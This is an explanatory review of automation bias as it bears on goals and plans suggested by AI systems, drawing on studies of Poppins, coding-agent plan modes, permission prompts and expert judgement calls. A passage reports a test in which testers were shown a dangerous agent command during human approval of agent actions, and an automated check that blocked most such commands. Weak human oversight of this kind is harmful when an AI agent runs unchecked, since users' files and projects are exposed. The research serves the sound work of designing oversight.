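# Automation bias and AI-suggested goals: why people accept them too readily and how to counter it

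## How AI systems come to suggest goals, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. Psychologists described it in the 1990s, in studies of pilots whose cockpit computers gave them warnings and instructions. Automated advice has since spread to medical diagnosis, office work and programming. Some AI systems now intervene earlier, by inferring what a person is trying to do and proposing it to them as a goal. A goal here means something the person intends to achieve, whether in the next few minutes or over years.

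In *Just-In-Time Objectives*, Lam, Guo and colleagues (2026) use an invented researcher called Mary to explain Poppins, a browser extension and web application that they built and tried out on real people's work. Mary is writing the part of a conference paper that describes the system she built, and she has looked at it for so long that she can no longer tell whether it makes sense. She opens a sidebar in her browser and clicks a button. Poppins reads her screen and proposes "Enhance technical clarity" as her goal.

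### From a screenshot to an objective

Lam and colleagues distinguish a person's goal from a system's objective, which is the goal as the system has written it down to work towards. An inferred objective is therefore a guess, and even if the guess is wrong, every later step of the program can run without a fault.

Mary's click captures an image of the visible window and the text of the page. She could also upload a file or paste text. In every experiment, the researchers gave Poppins only one screenshot per task, to see how well it would do with the least possible information. That image doesn't show what Mary decided yesterday or promised her co-authors by email.

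Poppins then passes the material to a language model that can read images (Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the published version), with a prompt that sets out the reasoning steps. The model works out which application is open and whether the user is writing the text or only reading it. It identifies the genre and how far along the work is, then lists the goals people commonly have at that stage, so its guesses about Mary start from what is typical of writers in her position. It considers the audience and compares the document with an ideal version to find what is missing. Last, it simulates how the user would react to various kinds of help, such as a grammar checker or advice on structure. It revises its list of goals after each step.

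The model returns each remaining goal with a name, a description of one or two sentences and a weight, which the prompt defines as the goal's estimated importance to the user, from 1 (not important) to 10 (very important). For Mary's screen, it returns "Enhance technical clarity" with a weight of 9 and "Strengthen evaluation presentation" with a weight of 8, and Poppins pursues the first because its weight is one point higher. When 205 people made the choice themselves, they took one of three suggested objectives in 97.8% of cases, but the one with the highest weight in only 42.9%.

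Poppins puts the chosen objective before the instructions for what it generates next, which in Mary's case is a panel of simulated experts who will comment on her draft. The panel includes a "Technical Writing Specialist" and a "Human-AI Interaction Researcher", who advises her to be clearer about the metrics behind her claims. Poppins also gives the objective to a second model, which scores each candidate expert from 0 to 1 on how relevant and helpful it is for that goal. Poppins then shows Mary the highest-scoring experts.

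Because of this double use, the ranking step cannot catch a mistaken objective. It ranks highest whichever output serves that objective best. Lam and colleagues tested how much the objective affects the ranking by running a second evaluator without it. The two evaluators agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also noticed that the winning outputs expressed the objective strongly but did not always match a general idea of quality.

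Elsewhere in the same worked example, Mary's section produces a different objective, "Strengthen the narrative argument". The advice changes too, and she is now told to stop describing the components one after another and walk the reader through the system as a user would meet it. Both objectives are sensible, but they lead to different rewrites of the same pages.

Poppins shows Mary its objectives, and she can select a rejected candidate, edit an objective's wording, add one of her own or delete one. She can do the same with the experts. If she does nothing, the program continues with its own first choice, so accepting the objective takes no effort and changing it takes some. Lam and colleagues saw participants confirm goals quickly unless the goals were noticeably off course, and they list this habit among the ethical risks of their method.

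### Objectives, plans and personal goals

A suggested goal is a goal or plan that an AI system proposes and that a person can accept, edit, replace or reject. These proposals vary widely in scope, so evidence about one kind may not apply to another.

The version of Poppins that its makers tested proposes a short-lived objective for the task on the screen. When Mary switches from writing to drawing a diagram in a design program, the next capture leads Poppins to propose "Create clear visual representations of the AI system" and build her a small diagramming tool. If the objective is poor, she loses the one to three minutes Poppins takes to respond, and perhaps an hour spent on feedback she did not need.

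AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, ask users to approve a plan. The documentation for xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a coding agent that explores the existing code and drafts a plan for the user to approve before it edits anything. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also has a plan mode for exploring code before changing it. xAI recommends planning for ambiguous architecture, unclear requirements and large restructurings, and advises users to skip it for renames and obvious bug fixes. The agent can also enter the mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous. People therefore see these plans mostly when they haven't fully decided what they want. When requirements are unclear, the agent has to fill the gaps as it drafts the plan, and a user who approves the plan approves those choices about goals along with the technical steps.

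The longest-range goals an AI system might suggest are personal goals for the coming weeks. Lam and colleagues point out that a user can change the time span of suggested objectives by rewriting the prompt that infers them. The system might then propose a task that takes a minute, such as "Highlight and delete other usages of an outdated system name", or an aim to pursue over many weeks, such as "Improve the clarity of my academic writing". The second is a high-level goal, a longer-lasting aim that should govern many smaller ones. The researchers present such goals as something their design allows, but their experiments tested objectives for current tasks. They did not directly test whether people accept a goal for the month as readily as one for the next ten minutes. A mistake in a longer-term goal would also be harder to spot, because a person's writing could become clearer in each session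 while she drifted away from what she most wanted to learn.

### Automation bias and its two errors

The study of automation bias began with aircraft because cockpits were among the first workplaces where a computer monitored the instruments alongside a trained person. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in a modern electronic cockpit, designed so that the automation could mislead them at certain points. They traced the problem to a mental shortcut in which pilots relied on the computer's cues instead of carefully checking the gauges themselves.

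Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error happens when someone acts on a wrong automated instruction without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured automation bias in 80 students doing a simplified flight task. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that called for a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

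Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

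The same experiment shows why people kept such aids. Students who had one responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those who did not. A judgement about a system has to count both the errors that automation bias causes and the benefit the aid brings.

Skitka then tested several remedies with 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, adding a second crew member, and telling students in training that they must verify did not reduce either error. Training that explained the two errors beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. The students were doing a laboratory task with instructions about gauges and map points, but the result still gives designers reason to doubt that putting "Please check that this is your goal" above a button will help.

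The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for governments, similarly defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It reports that the bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

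Both errors can also occur with goals. A person makes the first by adopting an unsuitable goal because the system proposed it, and the second by overlooking a goal that the system didn't list. For example, if Mary's section does not belong in the paper at all, neither of her two candidate objectives would lead her to ask whether it belongs, and no warning would prompt her to.

Automation bias is a tendency, and two further terms name its results. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or unsuitable. Over-acceptance is accepting a suggested goal that one would not have endorsed after thinking about it. Accepting a goal quickly is not necessarily over-acceptance. If Mary accepts "Enhance technical clarity" in half a second but would still have endorsed it after an afternoon's thought, she has not over-accepted. If she would have decided to work on her argument instead,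 she has, even if her prose really was unclear.

### Why a goal is harder to check than a fact

A suggested goal can be checked only against what the person would endorse. When a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, by contrast, a biopsy or the course of the disease can expose the mistake. Skitka could likewise count students' errors precisely, because the gauges in the experiment were always right and each response could be compared with them.

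In the experiments on Poppins, Lam and colleagues asked participants how accurate each inferred objective was for their task, since only the participants could judge. But "accurate" can mean that an objective describes what someone is doing or that it matches what they would choose to do. A screenshot is decent evidence of what someone is doing. Mary is editing technical prose, so a goal about technical clarity fits the screen. Whether she would choose to spend the day on clarity depends on her doubts about the argument, her deadline and her hopes for the paper.

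That second question affects autonomy as well as efficiency. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. They add that the values and motives must be one's own, not the product of manipulation or deception. A person can carry out a goal skillfully and still fall short of autonomy in this sense if she never considered whether she wanted the goal.

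A suggestion can also change the standard by which a person judges it. One participant in the Poppins sessions arrived without any goals and found that some of the program's suggestions matched a real need, saying, "I just didn't know until I saw it". The program may have helped this person recognise something already there, or the person may have taken up a reasonable-sounding goal and then felt it had been there all along. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help and their own opinions moved towards those the model suggested. That study concerned opinions rather than goals, but it gives a reason not to treat agreement just after a suggestion as independent proof that the suggestion was right.

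Lam and colleagues reply that language models already work towards objectives that nobody sees, and that a written objective at least gives the user something to override. That is a real advantage over an ordinary chatbot, whose standard for a good answer stays hidden. It also brings a new risk, because the system presents "Enhance technical clarity" to Mary as her own goal, which it does not do with a hidden default.

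Checking facts can still reveal problems with some goals. Mary can find out that a deadline has passed, or that a reviewer never asked for the change she is about to make. An agent's plan contains many factual claims, such as which parts of a program depend on which others, and a programmer can test them. Research on wrong factual advice therefore applies fairly directly to plans. It applies less directly to a goal that contains no error but isn't the one the person would have chosen.

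## How often people accept the goals and plans that AI suggests

The Poppins experiments measure most directly how often people accept AI-proposed goals, because participants judged objectives for their own work. Their main result is an acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that people accept. A high rate does not by itself mean that people accept suggestions too readily, since the suggestions may have been good. Other researchers have studied agents' plans, permission to run a command and experts' choices between methods, and some of their designs make it easier to tell when acceptance was a mistake.

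### Choosing among three inferred objectives

In the larger of their two online experiments, Lam and colleagues recruited 205 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person uploaded two screenshots of their own desktop, taken when they might have wanted help from an AI system, for a total of 410 cases. The tasks included creative writing, travel planning and résumés. Poppins immediately inferred objectives from each screenshot, and participants then named the most important goal for the task. They could choose one of the three highest-weighted objectives, shown in random order, or type their own. Poppins based its next outputs on the goal they chose.

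Participants chose one of the three suggested objectives in 97.8% of cases. The objective with the highest weight drew 42.9% of all choices, the second-highest 29.5% and the third 25.4%. Participants wrote their own objective in the remaining 2.2%, about nine of 410 cases.

If everyone had clicked at random, each objective would have received about a third of the choices. The options also appeared in random order, so position in the list does not explain why one objective led. At least some participants therefore read the options and preferred one, although they had also rated the highest-weighted objective for accuracy and usefulness, which may have made it more familiar. Participants almost never chose a goal outside the three options. The experiment cannot show whether those options narrowed what people considered, because nobody wrote down a goal before seeing them.

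Lam and colleagues warn against reading the result as 97.8% accuracy, since writing a goal takes more effort than selecting one. Someone with a slightly different goal could reasonably settle for the closest option. The researchers conclude only that the suggested objectives were relevant enough that almost everyone chose not to write their own.

The split among the three also matters for any system that starts work on its first guess, as Poppins does by default. In 57.1% of cases, participants named something other than the highest-weighted objective as their most important goal. If they had seen only that objective and a button to confirm it, many might have confirmed it, leaving no sign that they cared more about something else.

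The simplest explanation for the high acceptance rate is that most of the suggestions were good. Participants gave the highest-weighted objective an average rating of 1.92 on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). They rated 76.6% of these objectives "Accurate" or "Very Accurate", and 79.8% "Useful" or "Very Useful". A smaller experiment, in which 14 people captured their browser windows over three days, gave similar results, with 75.0% in the top two categories on both scales. When people in the larger experiment compared what Poppins produced with and without an objective, they preferred the version that used the objective in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on whether it was a simulated expert, a tool design or written feedback.

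Some participants may still have accepted objectives too readily. They rated about 23% of the highest-weighted objectives (roughly 96 of 410) below "Accurate", but wrote their own goal in only about nine cases. Many who gave these lower ratings probably found a better fit among the other two options, while others may have accepted an objective they considered only roughly right. The researchers report the ratings and choices separately, so we can't tell how many people did each.

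Both experiments also selected for tasks on which suggestions were likely to do well. The online participants picked their own screenshots, and in the smaller experiment a script kept only captures that suited AI help and showed enough of the task. Even so, people in the early stages of work, such as brainstorming, often preferred tools designed without an inferred objective. People who are still brainstorming are also less likely to have settled on a goal, so the average ratings may overstate how well suggestions serve those who most need to think about what they want.

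A suggestion can change the aim of a project. One participant in the online experiment, who had written a series of short stories, was delighted by the idea of linking them into a single narrative, commenting that "it never occurred to me". That first reaction doesn't show whether the suggestion was excellent or a distraction from eight or ten good separate stories.

### Confirming a goal in the laboratory

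Another 17 people, including the 14 from the smaller experiment, tried Poppins in one-hour laboratory sessions, thinking aloud while working on a writing task of their own. Lam and colleagues noticed the habit of quick confirmation in these sessions. They interpret it as a bias towards accepting the system's suggestions, but they don't report how often it occurred.

The ratings from the same sessions suggest that quick confirmation was often reasonable. Sixteen of the 17 participants rated the objectives "relevant" or "very relevant" when Poppins was generating experts, and 14 did so when it was generating tools. Nobody rated them lower than "somewhat relevant".

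Some participants had no clear goal to compare with the suggestion. One said they sometimes did not know what they wanted to change in their writing, and called an inferred goal "definitely a good starting point". Someone in that position does not abandon an earlier goal by confirming the suggestion quickly, but they may still be accepting it too readily if more thought would have led them to a different goal.

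Participants in the sessions also did not always use the control they had. Twelve said they had sufficient or very sufficient control over the experts, and 13 said so of the tools, compared with nine for an ordinary chat program. Yet some moved the cursor over the controls, or said aloud that they wanted to change a tool, and then left it as it was. Changing a tool took several clicks and up to several minutes of waiting. The schedule also set aside time for revising the experts but not the tools, which people used for only ten minutes. Their inaction is therefore weak evidence about how people treat goals, but it gives designers reason to be careful with usage logs, where these dissatisfied people would look the same as satisfied ones.

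### Trusting and rejecting plans

An agent's plan allows a firmer test because researchers can establish beforehand whether it is sound. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six everyday tasks with an AI agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. Its plans were flawed for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and sound for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

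The researchers divided participants into four groups. Two groups (127 people) had to use the agent's plan unchanged. The other two (121 people) could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. In each pair, one group could also correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan. For every task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. The share of people with calibrated trust ranged from 3% to 27% for the flawed plans and from 75% to 97% for the sound ones, depending on the task and group. The difference arose because people trusted nearly every plan. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, an average of about 87% of people trusted the flawed plans, and about the same share trusted the sound ones. Experience with language models made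 no measurable difference to how well people's trust matched the quality of the plans.

In the currency task, the agent's plan was plausible but wrong. The request called for two transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but between 80% and 89% of those who could not edit the plan still trusted it, and it failed for every one of them.

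The results for the other two flawed plans are harder to interpret because the plans often worked anyway. Among people who could not edit the plan, the agent still reached the correct result for 72% to 78% with the credit card plan and 42% to 44% with the repair plan. People who trusted the credit card plan were usually right about the outcome, but the researchers counted their trust as an error. The low scores for calibrated trust therefore overstate how often people were wrong to expect success, and the currency task is the best evidence of misplaced trust.

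Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem, although 104 of the 121 who could do so changed at least one plan. On the currency task, their edits raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing lowered the average quality of the repair plan and all three sound plans. On the alarm task, the agent reached the correct result for 89% to 95% of people who could not edit, but for only 75% to 82% of those who could. People who edit a plan instead of passively accepting it may still leave the faulty step in place and damage a good one. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

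The researchers in this experiment wrote each request, and participants judged whether the agent's steps would fulfil it. Participants did not choose any goals. They also had little at stake, with a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

Programmers using an agent for their own work appear to be more critical of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans. The figure does not separate cases where users disliked a technical choice from cases where the agent misunderstood what they wanted, and it does not show whether they rejected the right plans. It also comes from a company announcement that does not give the number of users or plans. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people accept whatever an AI system proposes, and it suggests that experiments with invented tasks may underestimate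 how much people resist when they have to live with the result.

### Approving a single action

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take individual actions, according to Anthropic. They therefore reject about 3% of these requests, compared with 39% of plans. Most of the commands are probably safe and routine, so an attentive user would approve most of them too. The approval rate cannot show how many users would notice a dangerous command.

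Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command by giving 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after the tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

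Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so they were not especially hard to recognise. However, the testers had no project of their own to protect, and might have looked more carefully at a command that could delete their own files. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

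A user can approve a permission prompt, which lets the agent run one command, without changing their mind about what the work is for. Carefully checking each command would not reveal an unsuitable goal either, because an agent can pursue one using only safe commands. The 13.6% figure is therefore little guide to how many people would notice that a suggested goal was wrong for them. It is relevant to agents that ask people to confirm goals as often as they ask for permission to run commands, because confirming goals could become just as routine.

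### Following an agent on judgement calls

When experts choose between two reasonable methods, the decision is more like choosing a goal, because no outside answer shows which option is right. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied such decisions with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies or treatments. Each participant analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary by the same researchers.

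The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree, followed by the final recommendation. For each of these five choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants did not know that the agent's preference was random.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. Because a coin flip determined which option that was, they would have agreed with the agent about 50% of the time if it had had no influence. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, its preference determined about 72% of the decisions. Participants would have made the other 28% the same way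 whatever the agent favoured, and half of those matched its preference by chance, which brings the total agreement to 86%.

Some of these participants may have had no view of their own before the agent offered one. But the agent's preference also made participants who had already taken a side 53 percentage points more likely to switch.

The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's preference shifted people's choices by 17 percentage points, which in a group of 50 could be chance (p = 0.069). However, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from the options the agent had favoured in the four earlier decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, the smaller choices a person accepts along the way can settle much of the final decision,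 even when that person makes it. The same could happen to someone who writes their own goal for a project but accepts an agent's suggestion for each stage.

Participants' accounts gave little sign of this influence. They mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

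The analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the agent, since both options were defensible each time and a good argument is a legitimate reason to choose one. The researchers leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. But a coin flip determined which argument they heard, so most of these decisions depended more on chance than on the analysts' own judgement.

### How directly the findings bear on goals

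The table ranks the findings by how closely they match the case of a person accepting a suggested goal.

| Rank | Finding | What people accepted or rejected | Who set the overall aim | Could the study identify mistaken acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lam and colleagues, Poppins | An objective for the current task | The participant | No, because nobody recorded a goal beforehand |
| 2 | Herdağdelen and colleagues, judgement calls | One of two defensible options | The researchers | No, but it could measure the agent's influence |
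| 3 | Anthropic, plans in Claude Code | A plan for programming work | The user | No |
| 4 | He and colleagues, everyday tasks | A plan for a fixed request | The researchers | Yes, by comparing trust with plan quality and results |
| 5 | Anthropic, permission prompts | A single command | The user, or the researchers in the test | Yes, in the test with dangerous commands |

The Poppins results come first because they are the only ones about goals, even though the study's design provides the least evidence on whether people accepted too readily. The findings on judgement calls rank above those on plans because the judgement calls had no correct answer and random assignment separated the agent's influence from agreement that would have happened anyway. The order of the two findings on plans is less certain. Claude Code users were pursuing their own aims, which makes their 39% rejection rate more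 relevant to goals, but the experiment by He and colleagues offers much better evidence about whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one.

The studies that can identify mistakes most clearly are also the least related to goals. The 97.8% from Poppins and the 13.6% from the permission test come from two different kinds of decision, so together they don't show that people accept nearly every goal and would miss most bad ones.

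## Why people accept suggested goals

Designers need to know why people accept suggested goals too readily, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, a quicker way to write a goal helps someone short of time but not someone who has no goal in mind. Researchers have tested the likely causes, but mostly in experiments with mazes, data tables, gambles and medical images rather than goals.

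### Saving effort

Accepting a suggestion takes almost no effort compared with checking it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. On this account, overreliance is a choice that depends on the effort required and the expected gain.

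An invented example shows how accepting every suggested goal can be sensible. Suppose Mary, the researcher who uses Poppins, needs 2 seconds to accept a suggested goal and 30 seconds to write her own. In 10% of cases, her own goal would be better and would save her 180 seconds of misdirected work. Writing every goal herself would therefore save her an average of 18 seconds of misdirected work per goal but take 28 seconds longer, so she saves time overall by accepting every suggestion.

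More generally, suppose Mary's own goal would be better in a share *p* of cases, a wrong goal wastes *L* seconds, and writing a goal takes *c* seconds longer than accepting one. Writing her own goal then saves time on average only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. With her figures, *p* must be greater than 28/180, or about 16%.

The tipping point depends heavily on the other figures. If Mary could write a goal in 10 seconds, it would fall to about 4%. If a wrong goal wasted an hour instead of three minutes, it would fall below 1%. Accepting a suggestion without thought may therefore suit a ten-minute task but be a poor way to choose a goal for the month.

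Mary could also think first and write a goal only when she disagrees with the suggestion. If she could always tell after 10 seconds of thought whether her own goal would be better, this approach would take an average of 12.8 extra seconds and save her 18. But if she recognized only half of the unsuitable goals, she would lose time overall.

This calculation assumes that Mary knows how often the suggestions are wrong for her. That would be hard for her to learn, because when she accepts a suggestion, she never sees how the work would have gone with a goal she wrote herself.

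Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people in all. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

People accepted more wrong suggestions from an AI on medium-sized mazes than on small ones, which were easier to solve unaided. On the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced overreliance because people could see where the route passed through a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" made no measurable difference, since following them took about as much work as solving the maze. In a small exploratory test, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Overreliance also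 fell when the payment for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents.

These results support the cost-benefit account for problems with a right answer. When an AI suggests a goal, an explanation makes only the facts behind the suggestion easier to check. Poppins could justify "Enhance technical clarity" by pointing to several long sentences, but that would not tell Mary whether she wanted to work on clarity.

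If people write their own goals more often when a designer makes writing quicker, or when a wrong goal would waste a day instead of a minute, they are probably accepting suggestions to save effort. Users may also describe this habit. In the interviews for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a few people working in cancer care described colleagues who found it easier to click and move on than to verify a result.

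### When saying no takes more work than saying yes

People can also lean toward accepting or rejecting a suggestion because the other choice means more work. Survey researchers have long known that people learn to give whichever answer spares them follow-up questions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do the same when reviewing AI suggestions.

Researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", which participants had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

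The people who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones, though the effect was weak. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because the extra work also discouraged them from rejecting correct figures, which roughly offset the added errors. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

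Accepting an unsuitable goal may waste all the work that follows, while rejecting a good one may waste only the half-minute it takes to write it again. A screen that reduces rejections of good and unsuitable goals equally could therefore leave people worse off.

A goal screen has this imbalance if people can confirm with one click but must fill in a blank box to disagree, as they had to in the Poppins experiment. A designer can test whether the imbalance matters by adding a button that rejects the goal without any typing. If rejections rise, some people had been accepting goals to avoid typing.

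The kind of error made a larger difference than the typing. Participants caught about 82% of misprinted figures and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. An unsuitable goal is probably more like a broken rule than a misprint, since its wording may not look wrong.

Beck and colleagues also found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but caught enough errors to be more accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Still, a company that tests a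 goal-suggesting tool only on enthusiastic volunteers may find fewer problems than it would with a broader group.

A bonus made no difference in this experiment, although money had reduced overreliance in the maze task. The payment schemes may explain this, since Vasconcelos and colleagues paid for every correct maze, while Beck and colleagues offered 75 pence only to the most accurate 10% of participants. Participants may also have already been trying their hardest, and a bonus wouldn't help those who didn't understand the rule.

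### Defaults and anchors

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Under the usual statistical assumptions, a shift of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about three-quarters.

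Results varied widely across the studies behind that average. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) points out that the analysis had an I² of 98%, which means that nearly all the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Many studies found no effect or the opposite effect. A designer therefore can't use the average to predict what a preselected goal will do.

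Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as recommendations or as something they already had. A preselected goal could work in both ways. Mary may read "Enhance technical clarity" as advice from a capable system, and because Poppins presents it as her own goal, she may feel that replacing it means giving something up. Nobody has shown that these effects carry over to goals, but a designer could test this by preselecting an objective for a random half of users and showing the other half the same objective unselected. If far more people accept the preselected version, the default accounts for much of the acceptance.

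An anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, can influence even people who ignore the default and write their own answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65.

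People have much better reasons to stay close to a suggested goal than to a number from a spun wheel. Mary might change "Enhance technical clarity" to "Enhance technical clarity in the evaluation section" and feel that she has made the goal her own, without considering any goal other than clarity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Designers should therefore suspect anchoring when people often edit suggested goals but rarely change the subject, and when people who write a goal before seeing any suggestion name a wider range of aims.

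### Trust built by a good record

People check a system less when it has usually been right. Psychologists call it complacency when people check less than the situation requires. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency mainly arises when people have several things to do at once and shift their attention from the automated task to the others. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it.

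In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. They noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the engine display to watch did not show this complacency.

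Radiologists can also follow a system that has just earned their trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop they caused.

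Beck and colleagues varied the AI's track record. Its first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but both groups did equally well on the next seven. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, or people may have arrived with opinions about AI that three examples could not change.

A system's good record is harder to interpret when its suggestions are goals. An unsuitable goal usually produces no alarm or error message, so a user may remember several poor choices as successes. And a system that has guessed her goals correctly through weeks of routine editing may have little evidence about what she wants when she starts to doubt the whole project.

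Complacency would appear in usage logs as a gradual change over several weeks, with users spending less time on each suggestion and accepting more of them even though the suggestions had not improved. The change should be greatest when users are busy with something else. Tiredness can produce a similar pattern within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when people approve so many requests from an agent that they stop paying close attention. This could explain why the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing 50 or more prompts. If a user's attention recovers after a break, fatigue is a more likely cause than complacency.

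### Having no settled preference

Sometimes a person has no goal to compare the suggestion with, whereas the explanations so far have assumed that she has one and fails to make the comparison. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, and that how they are asked affects their answer.

Slovic's evidence included experiments with pairs of gambles. One gamble offered a good chance of a small win, and the other a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble but then set a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting a fixed preference, they would have favoured the same gamble both times. He thought this happened because choosing drew their attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price drew it to the amount of money.

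A suggested goal could work in a similar way by drawing attention to one quality of the work. Before Mary clicks the button, she may have only a vague feeling that her section is not good enough. Once she reads "Enhance technical clarity", she looks for unclear sentences, finds some, and concludes that clarity was the problem. If Poppins had suggested strengthening the argument, she might have found weak arguments just as easily.

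People can also defend a choice they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. In some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials. Many gave reasons for their supposed choice, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

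The effect also occurs with choices that people care about. In a 2012 experiment, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people for their views on moral questions and secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original view. In later work on choices between faces, the researchers found that secretly swapping the chosen face could also change what people chose the next time, so a false belief about a past choice can become a real preference.

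These experiments show that a sensible explanation for a goal is poor evidence that the goal came from the person explaining it. The analysts in the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues gave such explanations when they repeated the agent's arguments as reasons for their own decisions. The swap experiments relied on deception, which an honest goal-suggesting system would not use. Participants also noticed some of the swaps, so the results don't show that people have no preferences.

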